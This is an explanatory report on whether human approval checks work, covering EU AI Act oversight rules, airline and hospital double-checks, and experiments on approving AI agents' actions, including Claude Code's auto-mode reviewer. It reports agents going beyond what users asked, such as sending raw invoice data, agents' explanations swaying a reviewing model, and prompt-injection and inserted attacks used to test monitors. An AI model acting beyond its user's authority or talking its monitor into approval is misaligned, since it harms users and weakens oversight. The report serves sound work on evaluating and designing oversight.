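Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that sort job applications or assess people's credit, so an agent that ranks job applicants could be covered, but one that helps a programmer write ordinary software usually won't be. If a company used an AI system to score its approvers, the audit itself might also fall under the rules, because the high-risk list includes tools for managing workers.

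*Article 14*, as posted by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be "enabled" to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, set these dates, according to the law firm Cooley.

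Neither Article 14 nor Article 26, which covers organisations that use high-risk systems, generally requires evidence that a person made a particular check. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, these organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A company could meet the logging duty by keeping a record of 400 clicks, with no information about what anyone examined.

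The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum work. The European Commission's *Article 12* page adds that the system's logs must identify the people involved in the verification. This comes close to requiring an independent double-check, but the required list of names would not show whether the second person had already heard the first one's answer.

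A regulator could still argue that oversight is not "effective" if people inspect only 22% of the actions they approve. Article 14 does not require an observational audit, but one would give either side useful evidence in that dispute. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications a company produces afterwards.

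In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, and these may be more detailed. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively.

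## Repairing, replacing or removing a check that is not being made

In the invented audit, staff inspected only 22% of the actions they approved. A company with this result can train people and enforce the rule, redesign the check, hand it to software or drop it. Training will help only if people have time to make the check and the check works.

### Training people and enforcing the rule

Continental Airlines' 1996 LOSA revealed problems with checklists and a lack of clear guidelines on when to abandon a landing, according to Merritt and Klinect (2006) in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*. Committees from several departments worked on solutions. The airline also gave all its pilots a one-day course on managing threats and errors, in which trainers went through the audit's findings. It repeated the audit in 2000.

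Accounts of the improvement differ. Merritt and Klinect quote a safety director at the airline, who reported better checklist use and a 70% fall in unstable approaches (those that did not meet the criteria for a stable landing). Slides by Continental Airlines (2006) give 70% as the fall in checklist errors and 60% as the fall in unstable approaches. Both accounts come from the company, so somebody may have attached the 70% to the wrong item. For unstable approaches, 60% is the safer figure because, according to the slides, recorded flight data confirmed the fall, whereas the checklist figure has no such support.

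Even a 60% fall between two small audits could be due to chance. About 5% of flights in the LOSA archive have an unstable approach, so an audit of 200 flights would find about 10. If a second audit of the same size found 4, the 95% confidence interval for the change would include no difference.

With enough flights, a before-and-after comparison can show that crews' behaviour changed, but not that the course caused the change. Continental's committees were working on other solutions at the same time, and aircraft, routes and pilots could also have changed over the four years. The pilots had also heard which mistakes the first observers recorded, so they knew what to be careful about when observers returned. The flight data reduce this last concern, because recorders work whether or not an observer is on board. To isolate the effect of a course, an airline could train half its crews first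 and compare them with the rest.

Dismukes and Berman expect little from just telling pilots to follow procedures exactly. They recommend teaching pilots why even skilled people miss checks, giving them detailed feedback on their checklist use, and reinforcing the monitoring pilot's duty to speak up. They also want examiners to pay more attention to checklists during line checks, and airlines to set up mentoring for new first officers.

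Dismukes and Berman also suggest that airlines look for "hotspots" in a flight, where pilots have to remember postponed tasks while doing several things at once, and move work to other points in the flight. They suggest that airlines examine whether their messages about fuel and punctuality contradict their safety rules. Of the eight crews who continued an unstable approach in the NASA study, five had stabilised the aircraft by 500 feet, so Dismukes and Berman ask whether requiring stability at 1,000 feet is realistic. They object most strongly to airlines that demand exact compliance on paper but expect pilots to bend the rule in practice.

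The case for enforcement is that crews who take deliberate shortcuts also make more unintentional errors and are more likely to mismanage threats, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But a badly designed procedure or a rushed schedule could cause both the shortcuts and the errors, so punishing the shortcuts might not prevent the errors. Merritt and Klinect warn that frequent non-compliance can be a sign that an airline has too many procedures. An airline that wants to enforce a rule can use line checks without breaking its promise to LOSA crews.

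Evidence from hospitals is thinner. Zhao and colleagues found only four studies of ways to get nurses to double-check more often. Education, reminders, feedback and barcode-based auditing all seemed to help, but the evaluations were limited and inconsistent.

Better compliance may not reduce errors either. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021), in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety*, describe a children's hospital in Michigan that ran at least four projects in five years to improve adherence to independent double-checks. Its medication error rate did not appreciably change. Training is most promising when people do not know what the check involves, as with the nurses in Derby whose written definitions of it rarely matched their hospital's policy.

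### Redesigning the check

A redesign can make a check easier to do properly or more likely to reveal an error. Dismukes and Berman suggest limiting checklist items that cover several components and requiring a separate answer for each component. On the Helios flight, a single "set" would then not have covered eight actions on the pressurisation panel.

An approval prompt can be redesigned by changing what it shows. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. Each participant used one of four screens:

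| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

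Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising it may have helped further. The adjusted reduction between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

The extra information took time to read. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with the simplest screen and 55 minutes with the last one. Participants also found the two most detailed screens considerably more demanding, so tired users might stop reading them.

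The results would look different in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and people approve safe and unsafe requests at the rates seen in the experiment. If the last screen replaced the simplest one, people would refuse about 190 more safe requests for each additional unsafe request they refused. In practice, people who seldom see an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds. The more detailed screens therefore look most useful for a small number of high-risk actions.

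Another approach is to ask people less often. Yan compared the participants who decided on every action with 44 who saw only the requests that an AI model referred to them, and with the 35 who wrote their own rules:

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model, which referred doubtful actions to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
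| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Its detection was perfect on this small set, but the protection still depended on people's answers. There is also no sign that receiving fewer prompts made participants more selective.

The rules did worst, mainly because most of them were set to "ask". For private data, a rule of "never" would have blocked every excessive action without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants could not know this when they wrote their rules. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would cover, and offering narrower rules after repeated approvals, such as one that allows messages to a single recipient.

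Yan added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The result was similar in the original sample, although only 16 people in it wrote rules. The rules group's difference from those who decided every time held up better under statistical correction than its difference from the model group.

A redesign can also move the check to a point where the person checking can see the effects and still reverse them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, presents a system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40% had caused damage that nobody could fully repair. The system still asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

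The researchers tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes stayed in the separate layer, where a user could still reject them. But a user might not notice them, since most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment handed over code with a silent defect. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and needed fewer answers from the user.

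### Handing the check to software

Software suits checks that compare one recorded fact with another. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), ISMP thinks bedside barcode scanning may be more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the patient, drug and dose. It thinks a second person may be more useful for catching a wrongly programmed pump or a mix-up between two infusion lines. A hospital could therefore automate part of a double-check and keep a second person for the rest.

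Judging an agent's actions is harder because the software must infer what the user wanted. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company said auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

Anthropic shows the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve something. In this respect, the model's check is more independent than that of a person who reads the agent's summary first. In tests, the reviewer was less accurate when it also saw the explanations and the output of the agent's tools.

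The most direct comparison with people is the experiment in which testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands auto mode let through, rather than 6, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

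This is strong evidence that auto mode is better than an inattentive reviewer, but it does not show how auto mode compares with a careful one. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Employees had refused some of these actions, and others came to light afterwards. Anthropic said then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. Auto mode often detected the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly treated them as actions the user had agreed to.

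Anthropic's other measures say less about manual review:

- In the comparison of flagged sessions, users had chosen their own mode.
- Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic had strengthened auto mode, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The published results include no human reviewers.
- Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection.

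Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It says that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, and it sells models for long tasks that repeated prompts would interrupt. It also chose the commands, the testers and the measures. In an outside stress test cited by Yan, automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

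An automated check can also interfere with legitimate work. In the earlier test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a monitor that traces where an agent's files came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. For one agent, the monitor cut test runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the monitor received incomplete records and blocked anything it could not assess, only 77% of harmless tasks were completed.

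An organisation that automates a check still needs to audit it, because automated checks can fail unnoticed, as the takeoff warnings at Detroit, Dallas and Madrid did without the crews knowing. Software is easier to test than people because it does not perform better when observed. A company can regularly submit known harmful requests in a test environment and count how many the software blocks.

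### Dropping the check

The Michigan children's hospital stopped requiring double-checks for most high-risk medicines in its intensive care unit after another medication error in 2019. Until then, when a nurse scanned one of these medicines, the computer locked until a colleague signed. Konwinski and colleagues report that finding a colleague took 7.5 minutes on average and sometimes as long as 32, and that recording the check took at least another five.

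Under the new policy, one nurse checks the medicine and asks a colleague only if they have a question. The hospital excluded chemotherapy, intravenous nutrition, and heart patients in another part of the building from the trial. In the first year, the rate of errors involving the affected medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. The unit saved about five hours of nursing time a day when half full, and 92% of nurses preferred the new system.

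A longer evaluation followed 4,417 children over 40 months. Westbrook cites it as evidence that errors, deaths and time in hospital did not increase. The difference in reported errors was not statistically significant, so the first-year fall does not prove that single-checking is safer.

The error figures also came from staff reports, which missed nearly every error in Flynn and colleagues' comparison. Removing the second nurse could make this problem worse, because that nurse might notice an error and report it. The hospital's results are good evidence against a large increase in obvious harm, but weak evidence about errors that nobody noticed. Having observers compare doses with prescriptions before and after the change would have been a better test.

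*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned 12-month study of six clinical services at three English NHS trusts. The hospitals will remove the electronic demand for a second signature, make a single check the default and train staff to do it safely. Researchers will watch nurses give medicines before and after these changes. The study has no randomised comparison group because its aim is to find out whether a full trial is practical. The protocol excludes cancer services.

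Under the English plan, newly qualified and temporary nurses will be able to ask a colleague about one difficult element, such as a calculation. This gives most support to inexperienced nurses, whereas the nurses who benefited from an independent second check in the Macquarie trial were experienced. But asking for help with a particular problem is different from waiting for a routine signature, so the trial does not show that the plan is mistaken.

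The main argument for removing double-checks is that nurses rarely make them independently and could use the time for other care. For the same Australian study, Westbrook puts that time at about 300 nursing hours a day at one hospital, while Fylan and colleagues put it at 133. Either figure is a lot of time for a practice that had no clear effect on errors when nurses did it in the usual way.

Some double-checks are also worth keeping. ISMP argues that independent double-checks are worth the effort if hospitals use them selectively and properly, and the results for experienced nurses in the Macquarie trial support this. A check that seldom finds anything can still be worthwhile if the error it finds would kill someone. All the English policies that Halligan and colleagues reviewed required double-checks for controlled drugs such as strong opioids, partly because a second person makes theft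 harder, a benefit that a study of medication errors would not measure.

Staff may also want to keep a check despite its faults. In the survey *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 28% of nurses agreed that the double-check was often a superficial routine, and nearly half said that two colleagues sometimes made the same error, but only 7% thought there were too many checks. Their support does not show that the checks work, but nurses may continue them informally if a hospital removes them without explaining why. In Michigan, support for single-checking rose from 58% to 91% after staff heard the evidence.

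### Choosing a response

An organisation can compare its options by multiplying the number of harmful errors that reach the check by the performance rate and the detection rate. The detection rate here should include only errors that nothing else would have caught. Suppose a company's staff receive 10,000 approval requests a month, of which 20 are harmful. They inspect 22%, each inspection takes two minutes, and an inspection reveals 60% of harmful requests. All the figures below are invented:

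| Response | Performance rate | Detection rate | Harmful requests stopped | Staff hours | Hours per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 22% | 60% | 2.6 | 73 | 28 |
| Train staff | 50% | 60% | 6.0 | 167 | 28 |
| Redesign the prompt, so that an inspection takes one minute | 50% | 80% | 8.0 | 83 | 10 |
| Automate, with five minutes to resolve each of 40 wrong blocks | 100% | 80% | 16.0 | 3 | 0.2 |
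| Drop the check | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | – |

Training stops more harmful requests, but stopping each one takes as much staff time as before, which comes to about $1,400 at $50 an hour. That is worth paying if a harmful request would cause $10,000 of damage on average, but not if it would cause $100. If training, redesign and automation all cost more than the harm they prevent, the company should drop the check, unless the law requires it or it serves another purpose.

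Automation does best in this example because of the assumed 80% detection rate, which the company would have to test on its own requests. Even at that rate, four harmful requests a month would get through. If one of them could destroy the only copy of a customer database, the average cost of a miss would be a poor basis for the decision. The company could also send the riskiest 1% of requests to a person and use the more detailed screen for them. At five minutes each, those 100 requests would take about eight hours a month.

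The two rates also help identify what needs fixing. If people seldom make a check that works well, the company should find out whether they lack time, information or a colleague before blaming their attitude. If they make the check reliably but it misses important errors, more training in the same procedure will not help. A company that knows only the performance rate should measure detection with seeded errors before spending money on compliance.

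Whichever response it chooses, the company should try it in a few teams first and audit those teams again with the same definitions. For a check that guards against serious harm, the company should keep the old procedure until the replacement has passed a test with seeded errors. If the company drops a check, it should decide beforehand what observed error rate would make it bring the check back.
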